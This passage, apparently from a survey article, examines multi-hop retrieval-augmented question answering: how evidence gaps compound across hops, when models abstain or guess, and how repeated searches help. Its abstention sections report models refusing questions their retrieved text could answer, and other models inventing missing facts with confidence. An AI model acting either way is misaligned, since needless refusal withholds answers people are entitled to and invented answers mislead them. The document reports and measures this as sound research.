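Retrieval was involved in 13 of the 20 cases, or 13 of 15 when counting only real failures. In 10 of those 13, the first draft had misdirected the search. The sample is tiny and the model dates from 2022, so the exact shares mean little today.

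A draft with the wrong answer can still help the next search if it names the right bridge entity. Another HotpotQA question asks for the seating capacity of the arena where the Lewiston Maineiacs, an ice hockey team, played their home games. The first draft gave 5,948, the capacity of a different arena in Maine, but it correctly named the team's arena as the Androscoggin Bank Colisée. With that name in the query, the second search found the right figure, 3,677.

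If wrong bridges are a major cause of failure, following several possible bridges at once should limit the damage. *Tree of Reviews* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested this by comparing a single chain of searches with a tree that follows several passages separately. With GPT-4 Turbo and the same prompt, the tree's recall of gold passages was 73.8% on HotpotQA, compared with 61.0% for the chain. On 2WikiMultiHopQA it was 79.4% against 62.4%, and on MuSiQue 48.5% against 39.4%. These results fit the idea that one wrong step can make the rest of a chain fail. However, the tree also discards irrelevant passages and can run many more searches, so the extra paths may not explain all of the improvement.

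*BridgeRAG* (2026) describes a system that ranks candidates for the second hop by reading them together with the first-hop passage. Wrong bridges account for 38% of the remaining gap between this system and a perfect retriever. The paper also warns that a wrong first passage can worsen the ranking for the second hop.

*Better Retrieval, Worse Robustness* (2026) studies spoken questions in which speech recognition software sometimes garbled the names. With Nigerian-accented speech, the loss in F1 was 36 to 67% larger for systems that combined entity links with repeated searches than for a single search. The combined systems were still generally more accurate, but they lose more when a name is garbled because they depend more heavily on getting the first entity's name right.

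### The chance of a complete chain

Write F₁ for the event that the system retrieves the passage for the first hop, F₂ for the second, and so on. For a question with n hops, the chance of retrieving them all is

$$P(F_1, \dots, F_n) = P(F_1)\, P(F_2 \mid F_1) \cdots P(F_n \mid F_1, \dots, F_{n-1}) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p_i$$

Here pᵢ is the chance that hop i succeeds, given that every earlier hop succeeded. *KiRAG* (Fang, Meng and Macdonald, 2025) formulates iterative retrieval similarly, with each step conditional on what the system has already retrieved.

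Suppose that each hop succeeds 70% of the time once the earlier ones have. The chance of a complete chain is then

$$0.7^2 = 0.49, \qquad 0.7^3 \approx 0.34, \qquad 0.7^4 \approx 0.24$$

A system that finds what it needs for each hop 70% of the time would still lack some of the evidence on three quarters of four-hop questions. Raising that rate to 80% would lift the share of four-hop questions with complete evidence from 24% to 41%, but reaching even half would take a rate of 84%.

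*Breaking the Evaluation Paradox* (2026) argues that multi-hop questions are hard mostly because errors at single steps compound, not because extra hops create a new kind of search problem. In its example, a system with 90% accuracy per step falls to 59% over five steps and 35% over ten.

The second search was about as easy as the first when the name was restored, which partly supports this view. But the argument treats the success rate per step as fixed. When a system loses the name or has to guess it, the success rate drops at later hops, so the chance of completing the full chain falls faster than it would if the rate stayed constant.

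### What the formula leaves out

The formula gives the chance of retrieving every passage, which is different from the chance of answering correctly. The model's parametric knowledge can supply the answer even when a passage is missing. It can also supply just the bridge entity, which lets the model skip a hop and search for the next fact directly.

In Kang and Li's results, with one search per question, GPT-4o-mini received all the gold passages for 46% of two-hop MuSiQue questions, 7% of three-hop ones and 1% of four-hop ones. If their 1,000 questions have the same mix of lengths as the full development set, that is about 26% overall. The model answered 41.2% correctly, so by this estimate it answered at least 15% of the questions correctly without all the gold passages. Parametric knowledge probably explains many of these, since the model got 23.9% right with no search. Other passages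 containing the same facts could explain some of the rest.

A system can also miss evidence when it takes a shortcut to the answer. One question asks who sent ships to the body of water between the Atlantic and the sea where the Rhine ends. Kang and Li's system began with a vague query about the last hop and happened to retrieve the right answer, Caesar, before it had identified either the North Sea or the English Channel.

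To answer a comparison question, such as which of two named people is older, the system needs both birth dates, so the probabilities of finding them still multiply. But failing to find one date doesn't affect the search for the other. Lee and Lim's system therefore writes all the sub-questions for a comparison at once. Questions that ask which film has the older director are harder, because the system must identify each film's director before it can look up that director's birth date.

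The formula also covers only retrieval, but some systems discard passages before the model reads them. *DetouR* (2026) therefore multiplies the chance of retrieving all the gold passages by the chance of keeping them all once retrieved, which gives the chance that they all reach the model. If a system retrieves 49% of chains in full and keeps 90% of those intact, the model receives 44% of chains in full. Repeated searches raise the chance of retrieving a full chain by giving a failed hop another try.

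### How often later facts turn up

Mo and colleagues counted the evidence at each hop on MuSiQue and found that it declines quickly along a chain. The last column gives the chance that a chain is still complete at that hop if every hop succeeds 70% of the time.

| Hop | Needed fact present | Hops counted | Constant 70% per hop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68.5% | 2,417 | 70% |
| 2 | 43.7% | 2,417 | 49% |
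| 3 | 30.7% | 1,165 | 34% |
| 4 | 18.5% | 405 | 24% |

The two columns match surprisingly closely, but they measure different things. Mo and colleagues counted a fact as present even if an earlier one was missing, so a complete chain can't be more common than its last fact. At most 18.5% of the four-hop questions had all four facts.

The later rows also cover only longer questions, since two-hop questions have no third hop and the last row includes only four-hop questions. If longer questions are harder from the start, part of the decline is due to question length rather than a hop's position in the chain. This does not affect the comparison between the first two rows, which cover the same 2,417 questions and already differ by 24.8 points.

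These two rows also imply that, after a successful first hop, the second hop succeeded at most 64% of the time (43.7/68.5). That maximum assumes the second fact was never found without the first; otherwise, the rate was lower. So even when the first hop had succeeded, the second hop's success rate was below the first's 68.5%.

The 9% rate of missing facts barely changes with depth, so Mo and colleagues attribute the decline to missing passages. By subtraction, passages would be missing for about 23% of first hops and 73% of fourth hops.

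Other systems show the same weakness at later hops. Fang and colleagues found that recall fell from one step to the next for every system they compared on HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA. Differences in the number of hops can't explain the drop on HotpotQA, where every question has two. Their own system outperformed the others only at later steps.

*SHREK* (2026) tests a system that searches along links between entities. The model refused to answer 42 of 500 MuSiQue questions, and in 32 of these cases the system had found the first supporting passage but not the second. This doesn't prove that the missing passage caused the refusals, because the same gap may be common among questions the model answered.

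### How often the whole chain arrives

Kang and Li measured complete chains directly by checking whether GPT-4o-mini received every gold passage for a MuSiQue question. Each system searched the same 11,656 passages.

| System | 2 hops | 3 hops | 4 hops | Words given to the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One search | 46% | 7% | 1% | 870 |
| HippoRAG 2 (linked passages) | 53% | 8% | 0% | 500 |
| LinearRAG (linked passages) | 61% | 28% | 19% | 4,110 |
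| LogicRAG (iterative) | 59% | 19% | 2% | 750 |
| Hi-Q (iterative) | 72% | 28% | 4% | 920 |
| IRCoT (iterative) | 76% | 37% | 7% | 780 |
| Self-Ask (iterative) | 83% | 41% | 14% | 2,590 |
| DeFT-RAG (iterative) | 76% | 46% | 18% | 390 |

The four older iterative systems retrieved the full chain for 19 to 41% of three-hop questions. This is far better than a single search, but most three-hop questions were still missing some of their gold evidence. Kang and Li's system reached 46%. LinearRAG did slightly better on four-hop questions but gave the model more than ten times as much text.

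The decline is steeper than a constant success rate per hop would produce. Self-Ask's 83% on two-hop questions implies about 91% per hop, which would give 76% at three hops and 69% at four, but the actual results were 41% and 14%. Those results imply average rates per hop of about 74% on three-hop questions and 61% on four-hop ones. Lost names and wrong bridges probably explain some of this drop, and longer questions may also have harder individual hops.

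Wei and colleagues found a related pattern in their baseline search agent's errors. Missing evidence accounted for 57.5% of errors on two-hop questions, 73.9% on three-hop questions and 75.0% on four-hop questions. Cases where the agent had every gold passage but still reasoned wrongly fell from 12.5% of errors to 0.8%, presumably because the agent rarely had all the passages for questions with more hops.

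How much recall drops with each hop also depends on the type of text. *RARE* (2026) tested an embedding search on collections with different amounts of repetition. On general Wikipedia text, strict recall in the top ten results fell to 66.4% at four hops. On financial documents, it fell from 90.1% at one hop to 8.5% at four, well below the 66% expected if each hop had succeeded 90.1% of the time. The paper attributes this to near-duplicate passages, which fill the top ten with the same fact and leave no room for the others.

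Much stronger agents also do worse on longer chains. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested agents built on models from six labs, under an easier "clean" condition and a "buried" one. Every agent answered all the two-hop questions correctly in the clean condition and at least 91.7% of them in the buried one. The lowest scores were at four and five hops, where the agent using Fable, an Anthropic model, scored 68.0% and 71.4% in the buried condition. A score of 68% over four hops corresponds to about 91% per hop. The scores are for final answers, so they reflect reasoning errors as well as missing evidence. The hop counts come from the test's design, and agents may have been able to take shortcuts.

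## What models answer when the needed fact is missing

When a hop lacks its fact, the model can still give the right answer, give a wrong one, or reply that it has no information. It can also do any of these when the context is sufficient, meaning that the retrieved text contains enough for a definite, plausible answer. That makes six outcomes:

| Reply | Sufficient context | Insufficient context |
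|---|---|---|
| Right answer | The model used the text, or already knew the answer | The model remembered, inferred or guessed |
| Wrong answer | The model misread the text, or the text was wrong | The model guessed, or remembered wrongly |
| "No information" | Avoidable, because the fact was in the text | Warranted if no other search could find the fact, otherwise avoidable |

The reply "Not mentioned" to the Neighbors question was probably accurate for the passages in the prompt, so the model arguably responded correctly. The system as a whole still failed, and the failure was avoidable, because a second search found the birthplace.

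Correct answers from insufficient text are also hard to judge. Jonah and colleagues recorded some that probably came from models ignoring the instruction to use only the supplied text. These answers help a user who only wants the answer, but they are much less useful to someone who has to check them against a source, because the passages don't fully support them.

### What accuracy hides

Suppose three systems each get 100 questions, and their searches return sufficient text for 60 of them. The numbers are invented:

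| Outcome | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient, right | 50 | 50 | 20 |
| Sufficient, wrong | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Sufficient, "no information" | 0 | 5 | 35 |
| Insufficient, right | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Insufficient, wrong | 35 | 5 | 5 |
| Insufficient, "no information" | 5 | 35 | 5 |

Systems A, B and C all have an accuracy of 50%. A rarely abstains and gives 45 wrong answers, while B gives 10 and usually abstains when it lacks the evidence. C has the same totals as B (50 right answers, 10 wrong ones and 40 abstentions), but it abstains on 35 questions whose answers were in its prompt and gets 30 right without the evidence. B needs better search, while C needs a model that makes better use of its passages.

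B's abstentions may also be less justified than they look. If another search would have found the missing fact for 25 of the 35 questions with insufficient text, B could have avoided 30 of its 40 "no information" answers.

One partial remedy is to penalize wrong answers. Give a right answer 1 point, a "no information" answer 0 and a wrong answer −λ. A model whose answer has a chance p of being right then gains from answering only if

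$$p - \lambda(1 - p) > 0 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > \frac{\lambda}{1 + \lambda}$$

Plain accuracy sets the penalty λ to 0, so even a wild guess is worth making. With λ = 1, the model should answer only when it is more likely right than wrong, and with λ = 3, only when it is at least 75% sure. At λ = 1, System A scores 5 points because its wrong guesses are penalized, while Systems B and C score 40 each, so the score still doesn't distinguish B from C.

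### Results for models from 2024

Joren and colleagues measured these outcomes on questions meant to be hard to answer without the text. People, not an automatic rater, judged whether each context was sufficient.

| Model | Sufficient: right | Sufficient: "no information" | Sufficient: wrong | Insufficient: right | Insufficient: "no information" | Insufficient: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
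| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1% | 1.6% | 14.3% | 9.6% | 50.0% | 40.4% |
| GPT-4o | 82.5% | 4.8% | 12.7% | 23.1% | 61.5% | 15.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7% | 11.1% | 3.2% | 9.6% | 53.8% | 36.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 77.8% | 4.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% | 73.1% | 19.2% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.4% | 3.2% | 25.4% | 9.6% | 55.8% | 34.6% |

The percentages are consistent with samples of 63 questions with sufficient text and 52 without, so small differences mean little. With insufficient text, every model abstained on at least half of the questions but still answered 15 to 40% of them incorrectly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made the fewest errors with sufficient text, partly because it abstained on 11.1% of those questions when it could have answered from the text.

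With insufficient text, guessing raised GPT-4o's score at λ = 1 but sharply lowered Gemini 1.5 Pro's. GPT-4o gave 12 right answers and 8 wrong ones, while Gemini gave 5 right and 21 wrong.

The models did much better on public benchmarks, where they answered 35 to 62% of questions correctly despite insufficient text. For these benchmarks, the researchers' automatic rater, rather than people, judged whether the text was sufficient. On MuSiQue, GPT-4o got 61.4% right with insufficient text and 83.4% with sufficient text. The rater judged 55.4% of the MuSiQue contexts insufficient, so nearly half of GPT-4o's right answers were to questions whose text the rater considered insufficient.

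Joren and colleagues think parametric knowledge explains most of this. GPT-4o answered 48.0% of HotpotQA questions correctly without any text. Some correct answers are lucky guesses on two-way comparisons. In other cases, the text contains part of the reasoning chain and the model fills in the rest. One question asks which role an actress from *Claudine's Return* played in *Married... with Children*. The text names the film's actresses but not their television roles, so a model with parametric knowledge of the sitcom can supply the answer.

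The rater's mistakes probably inflate the figures too, especially on MuSiQue. The models got only 8 to 23% right on the hand-labeled questions, which were harder to answer from memory and weren't affected by the rater's errors.

### Whether retrieved text makes models overconfident

Joren and colleagues also found that models abstained less with retrieval than without it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstention rate fell from 84.1% to 52%, GPT-4o's from 34.4% to 31.2% and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 100% to 18.6%. Joren and colleagues suggest that any retrieved text, even when insufficient, makes a model more confident.

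A model that has just received the answer should give it rather than abstain, so a fall in abstention isn't bad in itself. Gemini's 100% abstention rate matches its result on FreshQA, a set of questions whose answers change over time, where abstaining without a search is sensible. The supplied text was sufficient for 77.4% of those questions. A model that abstained exactly when the text was insufficient would abstain on 22.6% of them, not far above Gemini's 18.6% if that figure covers the same questions.

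The rise in wrong answers is stronger evidence. *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) describes the same experiments and reports that Gemma answered 10.2% of questions wrongly with no text and 66.1% with insufficient text. The first figure appears to cover all questions and the second only those with insufficient text. Those questions may be harder, so the text may not account for the whole increase.

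Retrieval had a more mixed effect on Mistral 7B, a small open-weight model. On MuSiQue, its abstentions fell from 29.8% to 11.8% and its wrong answers fell from 63.6% to 59.4%, because it got many more questions right. On HotpotQA, its abstentions rose from 7.6% to 9.2%.

Small models differ widely in how often they abstain. With retrieved text, Llama 3.1 gave "no information" answers to 53.6% of MuSiQue questions, and Mistral to 11.8%. Llama's rate is close to the 55.4% of contexts rated insufficient, but some of its abstentions were probably avoidable. Joren and colleagues report that the smaller models, including Llama 3.1, often abstained or answered wrongly even with sufficient text.

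### Training a model to abstain

To see whether training would help, Joren and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral, meaning that they continued its training, on 2,000 questions. In two versions they replaced the answers to 400 of the questions with "I don't know", choosing either random questions or ones whose text the rater had called insufficient. These are the results on MuSiQue, all with retrieved text:

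| Mistral version | Right | "No information" | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 28.8% | 11.8% | 59.4% |
| Trained on the usual answers | 31.4% | 0% | 68.6% |
| "I don't know" for 400 random questions | 23.0% | 1.2% | 75.8% |
| "I don't know" for 400 insufficient contexts | 23.0% | 2.2% | 74.8% |

After training, even the models that had seen 400 examples of "I don't know" abstained far less than the original model, and they also answered fewer questions correctly. The researchers may have contributed to the drop in abstention by keeping whichever saved version had the most right answers, since that rule favors a model that guesses.

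Later models trained to abstain do so more often, but they also abstain on answerable questions. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested Trust-Align 3B, a small model fine-tuned to abstain. It responded that it lacked the answer to 89.3% of unanswerable questions, compared with 35.7% for the model it was based on, but it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones. Two other models trained to abstain showed the same kind of trade-off, and abstained on questions that other models answered correctly.

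### Selective answering

Selective answering leaves the model alone and adds a separate step that decides whether to show its answer. Two measures describe the result:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{questions answered}}{\text{all questions}}, \qquad \text{selective accuracy} = \frac{\text{right answers}}{\text{questions answered}}$$

In an invented example, System A answers 95% of questions (its coverage) and gets 53% of those right (its selective accuracy). System B has a coverage of 60% and a selective accuracy of 83%. A system can usually raise its selective accuracy by answering fewer questions, so a fair comparison tests both systems at the same coverage.

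To decide when a model should abstain, Joren and colleagues combined a rater's verdict on whether the text was sufficient with the model's confidence in its own answer. Abstaining whenever the rater called the text insufficient would discard nearly half of GPT-4o's correct answers on MuSiQue. To measure confidence in open-weight models, they sampled 20 answers and asked the model five times whether each one was correct. For commercial models, where so many calls would be expensive, they asked for the two most likely answers and a probability for each.

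With c as the model's confidence and s as 1 for sufficient text and 0 for insufficient, a logistic regression then estimates the chance of a wrong answer:

$$P(\text{wrong}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w_0 + w_1 c + w_2 s)}}$$

The weights w come from examples whose outcome is known. The system abstains when the estimated risk exceeds a chosen limit. Raising that limit increases coverage but generally lowers selective accuracy. The system does not require the gold answer at the time of use.

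The method raised the share of given answers that were correct by 2 to 10% for Gemini, GPT and Gemma. On HotpotQA, it beat confidence alone by more than 10% for Gemma at low coverage, and by more than 5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro at about 70% coverage. On MuSiQue, the sufficiency verdict did not help Gemma, and its fitted weight was zero. Gemma got only 18.4% of those questions right overall, so its confidence may already have been enough to identify most of the few correct answers.

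Selective answering can replace a wrong answer with "no information", but it can't supply the missing fact. If another search would have found that fact, the abstention was avoidable.

### Unanswerable questions in newer tests

MuSiQue's unanswerable questions are the closest match to a failed multi-hop search. *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (2025) uses a version that replaces one or more gold paragraphs with the most similar wrong ones, so the model sees plausible but incomplete evidence. Results for 2026 models on such questions seem scarce, and most recent evidence comes from other data.

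*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) contains more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets, including MuSiQue. The 8B and 405B versions of Llama 3.1 abstained when they should at almost the same rate. Two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less on average than their counterparts without it. The two reasoning models often invented the missing information, and sometimes gave a definite answer after expressing doubt in their reasoning.

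Many of these questions, such as matters of opinion and math problems with a missing number, have little to do with retrieval. The models, including GPT-4o and OpenAI's o1, are also old now. A language model labeled the replies, and its labels matched human labels only 88% of the time.

DeclineCraft tests retrieval directly and uses newer models. Thakur and colleagues built a search collection from the March 31, 2025 version of a wiki about the video game *Minecraft*. They wrote 700 questions that this collection could answer and 300 about things the wiki documented only later. One of those 300 questions is how many armor points copper horse armor provides. The retrieved pages list leather, iron, gold and diamond horse armor, but not copper.

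The replies show why the wording of a refusal matters. Gemma 4 31B said that the text didn't contain the answer. Qwen3 32B said that copper horse armor was not a recognized item, so it would provide 0 points. Thakur and colleagues call this a premise denial and don't count it as a correct abstention, because an old wiki can't show that an item doesn't exist today. Llama 3.3 70B, without retrieval, invented an answer of 8, when the correct answer is 4.

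They tested 27 models, some of them both with and without step-by-step reasoning, for 40 configurations in total. The averages are below, with the third column calculated by subtraction:

| Search | Correct abstention on unanswerable questions | Premise denial | Other answer | Accuracy on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.1% | 32.4% | 50.5% | 24.3% |
| One | 56.4% | 13.8% | 29.8% | 68.5% |
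| Up to three | 46.4% | 17.5% | 36.1% | 69.3% |

Retrieval made models abstain more often in this comparison, whereas Joren and colleagues found that it made them abstain less. Their comparison seems to have covered all questions, including many that models should have answered, while this one covers only questions where abstaining was correct. The retrieved text may also help in a case like the horse armor, because a list of the other materials makes the omission easier to detect.

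More searching then undid part of the gain. GPT-OSS 120B abstained on a question about the Sulfur Cube after one search, but after further searches it found a passage on Magma Cubes and answered from that. Retrieving ten passages per query instead of five also lowered correct abstention, as did adding both query rewriting and reranking. The repeated-search system prompts the model to judge whether its passages are enough, so the change in prompt may explain some of the drop.

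Another possible explanation is that few documents state that a fact is unknown, so a longer search mostly adds plausible material. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to write such documents, for example by citing a lack of historical records, and added them to the search collection.

The rate of correct abstention after one search ranged widely, from 13.0% for Qwen3-Next 80B to 87.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning turned off. That version of Gemini was cautious in general, attempting only 78.7% of the answerable questions. Gemini 3 Flash had a better balance, with 71.3% correct abstention and 95.1% of answerable questions attempted. Neither size nor release date had a statistically significant link with correct abstention, although larger models were more accurate. Most of the tested models were small or mid-sized, so the results are weak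 evidence about the strongest models of late 2026.

Avoidable abstention was fairly rare. After one search, 37 of the 40 configurations attempted at least 95% of the answerable questions, but the search had returned the passage with the answer for only 91.0% of those questions. These configurations must therefore have answered some questions without that passage.

### Misleading and partly helpful passages

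A failed search usually still returns some text, and that text affects whether the model abstains. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, tested three small models on HotpotQA and Natural Questions, a set of mostly single-hop questions. The models were prompted to abstain if the text didn't contain enough information. When similar-looking passages replaced the gold ones, the models answered at most 3% of the questions.

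Setiawan then replaced the right answer in a gold passage with a wrong one, such as "Anne Archer" in place of the singer Tami Lynn. The models now answered 41.6% of the questions. Of those responses, 63% repeated the planted answer and only 3% were correct.

Setiawan counts all these answers as failures, which seems a little harsh. The altered passage is sufficient in Joren and colleagues' sense, and nothing else in the prompt contradicts it, so only a model that already knows the answer could notice the problem. Setiawan tried to use that knowledge by asking each model the question again without passages and having it abstain if its two answers conflicted. This cut the answer rate on misleading text to 13.3%, but it also discarded many correct answers.

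True but incomplete passages can have a similar effect. Rayeed, Stewart and Ma (2026), in *CLADE*, give the example of a question about which disease the drug lovastatin treats. The expected answer is familial hyperlipidemia, but the passage mentions only hyperlipidemia, the broader family. They gave models five diseases to choose from, plus the option "Not enough information to tell":

| Model | Abstained, passage names neither | Abstained, passage names the family | Right, passage names the family | Wrong, passage names the family |
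|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 83.8% | 55.3% | 26.5% | 18.1% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 45.0% | 18.1% | 37.2% | 44.7% |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 75.0% | 43.3% | 30.2% | 26.5% |

The questions in the two groups differ, so Rayeed and colleagues compared each one with the same question asked without a passage. After this correction, naming the family still reduced abstention by 13.8 points. They also edited passages that named the exact disease. Replacing the disease's name with its family's reduced abstention by 17.4 points compared with deleting the sentence that named it. A larger 14B model had the same problem, and telling the models to abstain when a passage named only a broad category didn't solve it.

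Models are probably also prone to guess on multi-hop questions. A search that finds the author of "Neighbors" but not his birthplace returns text that is relevant and accurate but lacks the fact needed to answer. The analogy is loose, because a disease family narrows the possible answers much more than an author's name narrows the possible birthplaces.

Earlier messages in a conversation also affect how often models abstain. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026), a confident claim in a previous reply lowered Gemma's abstention by 31.9 points when the evidence was neutral. When a user insisted on the claim, abstention rose by 41.3 points for gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, and by 21.1 points for Qwen3.5. This increase may not reflect greater caution, because the user asked the model to confirm the claim and the scoring counted "I can't confirm that" as an abstention.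 Nemotron, another open-weight model, hardly ever abstained under any wording.

### Whether a refusal is better than a guess

The case for refusing is that readers often can't tell a wrong answer from a right one, but after reading "no information" they at least know to look elsewhere. Thakur and colleagues add that an AI agent using the answer may be even less likely than a person to notice an unsupported claim. Where errors can do serious harm, as in medicine, λ is high and the model should abstain unless it is nearly certain.

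The argument against refusing is that it leaves the question unanswered, and a system can avoid every error by refusing everything. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026) counts a refusal as a failure when the model had enough information to answer. Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, failed this way at a rate of 0.120, and smaller models such as Llama 3.1 8B tended to refuse too often. The argument is stronger for HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue, because their collections contain the gold passages for every answerable question. A "no information" answer to one of those questions is avoidable unless a needed fact is missing or no reasonable query can reach the passage.

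Both arguments can be right about the same reply. Once the passages are fixed, refusing may well be the model's best option. The system, however, can also search again. Let r be the chance that further searching ends in a right answer, w the chance that it ends in a wrong one, and k the cost of the extra searches, measured in points. Searching beats refusing when

$$r - \lambda w > k$$

In DeclineCraft, up to two more rounds of searching raised accuracy by 0.8 points on answerable questions but lowered correct abstention by 10 points on unanswerable ones. If right answers and correct abstentions count equally, and the time and compute for searching are ignored, the extra rounds improve the overall result only when fewer than about 7% of questions are unanswerable. However, the first search had already found the needed passage for 91.0% of the answerable questions, which left little room for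 improvement. There is much more room on MuSiQue, because a single search rarely returns every gold passage for the longer questions.

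## Searching again when the evidence is missing

A second search helps only if it differs from the first, because the same query sent to the same retriever returns the same passages. Methods that search again therefore change the query, look at more passages, or do both. The methods in this section keep no running record of what has been found and what is still missing, although some carry text from one search to the next.

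### Five ways to search again

The idea is older than language models. In pseudo-relevance feedback, which grew out of work from the 1970s, the search program treats its top results as relevant, adds their most frequent words to the query and searches again. *Test-time Corpus Feedback* (Rathee, V and colleagues, 2026) surveys this method and its successors, and notes that the method works poorly when the relevant documents share no words with the query.

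In 2022 and 2023, researchers began using text written by the language model as the next query. The table gives invented examples of the query each method might send for the Neighbors question after the first search has found that Raymond Carver wrote the story.

| Method | Second search |
|---|---|
| Rephrasing | "In which town was the writer of Neighbors born?" |
| Self-Ask (2022) | "Where was Raymond Carver born?" |
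| IRCoT (2022) | "Neighbors is a short story by Raymond Carver." |
| ITER-RETGEN (2023) | "Neighbors is by Raymond Carver, who was born in Portland. What city was the author of Neighbors born in?" |
| Widening | The original question, with 20 passages instead of 5 |

Rephrasing the query helps when the passage uses different words for the same thing. It does not add a missing name, so here the second query is hardly better than the first.

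Self-Ask splits the question into follow-up questions and answers each with a separate search before writing the next. IRCoT has the model reason one sentence at a time and uses the latest sentence as the next query. *ReSCORE* (2025) describes a closely related method with an explicit stopping rule. If the model replies "unknown", it writes one sentence on what the passages contributed, and the system adds that sentence to the query and searches again. The model sees its earlier sentences in later rounds but never revises them.

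Shao and colleagues' ITER-RETGEN, which searches with a draft answer, worked about as well as Self-Ask, which splits the question into smaller ones. On HotpotQA, ITER-RETGEN got 71.2% of questions right after two rounds of drafting, compared with 64.8% for Self-Ask. It used two model calls and 10 paragraphs per question, while Self-Ask used 3.2 calls and 16 paragraphs. On two-hop MuSiQue questions, Self-Ask was slightly ahead, at 42.9% to 41.0%. Both systems ran on a GPT-3.5 model, so the comparison is mainly of historical interest.

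A system can widen its search without changing the query. It can pass more results to the model, or fetch a longer list and have a reranker pick the best few. Rathee and colleagues also describe systems that link similar documents in advance and, after a search, add the neighbors of the best results. Unlike reranking, this can bring in a passage that the first search did not return.

### The chance of success over several tries

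The formula for a complete chain of hops can be extended to repeated searches. Let r be the share of hops whose passage is reachable, meaning that some query the system could have sent would return it. Let a be the chance that one search finds a reachable passage. If the searches are independent and every hop gets m tries, the chance of completing an n-hop chain is

$$P = \Big(r\,\big[1 - (1 - a)^m\big]\Big)^n$$

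Suppose that a tenth of passages are unreachable and that the first search succeeds at 70% of all hops. Then r = 0.9 and a = 0.7/0.9 ≈ 0.78. With one search per hop, a four-hop chain is complete 24% of the time. A second try raises the success rate per hop from 70% to about 86%, and the chance of a complete chain to

$$\big(0.9 \times [1 - 0.22^2]\big)^4 \approx 0.54$$

On these assumptions, a second try more than doubles the share of complete chains, and a third adds only nine percentage points, bringing it to about 0.63. Further tries cannot raise the share above 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66, because about a third of four-hop questions have at least one unreachable passage.

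### Why retries tend to fail together

Real searches are not independent. If the first query failed because it lacked a name, a reworded query usually lacks it too. Both queries also go through the same retriever, so a passage that scores poorly for one wording will often score poorly for another.

*ReSCORE* offers a direct test. It compares three queries for the second search, using a retriever trained for this kind of system. The system skips passages that it has already retrieved, so sending the same question again returns the next eight on the list. These figures, calculated from the reported recall, show what share of the gold passages still missing after the first search turned up in the second:

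| Second query | MuSiQue | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same question again | 1% | 1% | 2% |
| The question, rewritten by the model | 21% | 22% | 72% |
| The question plus the model's latest sentence | 30% | 43% | 61% |

The first search found between 42% and 51% of the gold passages. If searches were independent and every passage were equally easy to find, a second search would find a similar share of the remaining ones. Going further down the first search's results found almost none of them. Changing the query helped, but on MuSiQue it still found a smaller share than that.

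On 2WikiMultiHopQA, the changed queries did better than that, because a new query can include information found by the first search. For example, once the system knows the name of a film's director, it can easily find the director's birth date by searching for that name. A second search therefore helps most when the first has partly succeeded.

Let s be the chance that the second search finds a passage that the first one missed. The success rate per hop is 0.7 + 0.3s. Independence in the example above corresponds to s = 0.52, which gives the 54% for four hops. The MuSiQue figures of 21% and 30% give only 34% and 39%, though both are still better than the 24% without a second search. The MuSiQue figures come from searches for whole questions, so they are only a rough guide to single hops.

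The retriever's training also matters. Before its extra training on multi-hop questions, the same retriever found only 5 to 21% of the missing passages in the second search, depending on the benchmark. A rewritten query can also lose part of a long question. Adding a sentence to the original question avoids this, and *ReSCORE* suggests that this is why this method did better than rewriting on MuSiQue and HotpotQA, where the questions are longer.

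Searching more than twice adds very little. Shao and colleagues found that the retrieved paragraphs contained the answer 49.5% of the time on HotpotQA in the first round, 66.1% in the second, and 67.1% after seven. On MuSiQue, the rate went from 18.6% to 32.3%, and then to 32.9%.

When a system has answered a question wrongly, starting over will probably fail too. In *Doctor-RAG*, Jiao, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected questions that three search agents had answered wrongly and ran the agents on them again from the beginning. Using Qwen3 8B, a small open-weight model, the agents correctly answered 15 to 19% of the failed HotpotQA questions and only 4 to 7% of the failed MuSiQue questions on the second run.

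### Searching only where a fact seems to be missing

A system that could tell which hops lack the fact they need could search again only for those hops. Mo and colleagues trained a detector to identify them. Their question-answering system already runs a separate search for each sub-question, as Self-Ask does, so the experiment measures what a further search adds.

The detector is DeBERTa-v3-large, a language model that is small by current standards, with 435 million parameters. It takes a sub-question and the passages retrieved so far, and predicts whether the passages contain the needed fact. It was trained on 46,610 hops from the MuSiQue training questions, labeled by GPT-4.1-mini. On new questions, its predictions matched GPT-4.1-mini's labels for 79.4% of hops. A version given only the sub-question matched 63.6%, so the detector does use the passages.

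Judging by its precision and recall, the detector missed about 18% of the hops that lacked their fact, and about 22% of its alarms were false. This may be partly because it reads at most 1,500 characters, or roughly three short paragraphs. By the fourth hop the system can have retrieved a dozen passages, so the detector may never see the newest ones.

At each flagged hop, the system did one of two things. In the first version, the model rephrased the sub-question and the system added three more passages. In the second, the system fetched 20 candidates and a reranker kept the best three. Mo and colleagues compared this with no extra search and with an extra search at every hop. For rephrasing they also tried a perfect detector of missing passages, which used the gold labels. All of the results below use BM25:

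| Benchmark and method | No extra search | Every hop | Flagged hops | Hops truly missing the gold passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue, rephrasing | 51.9% | 54.6% | 55.6% | 54.9% |
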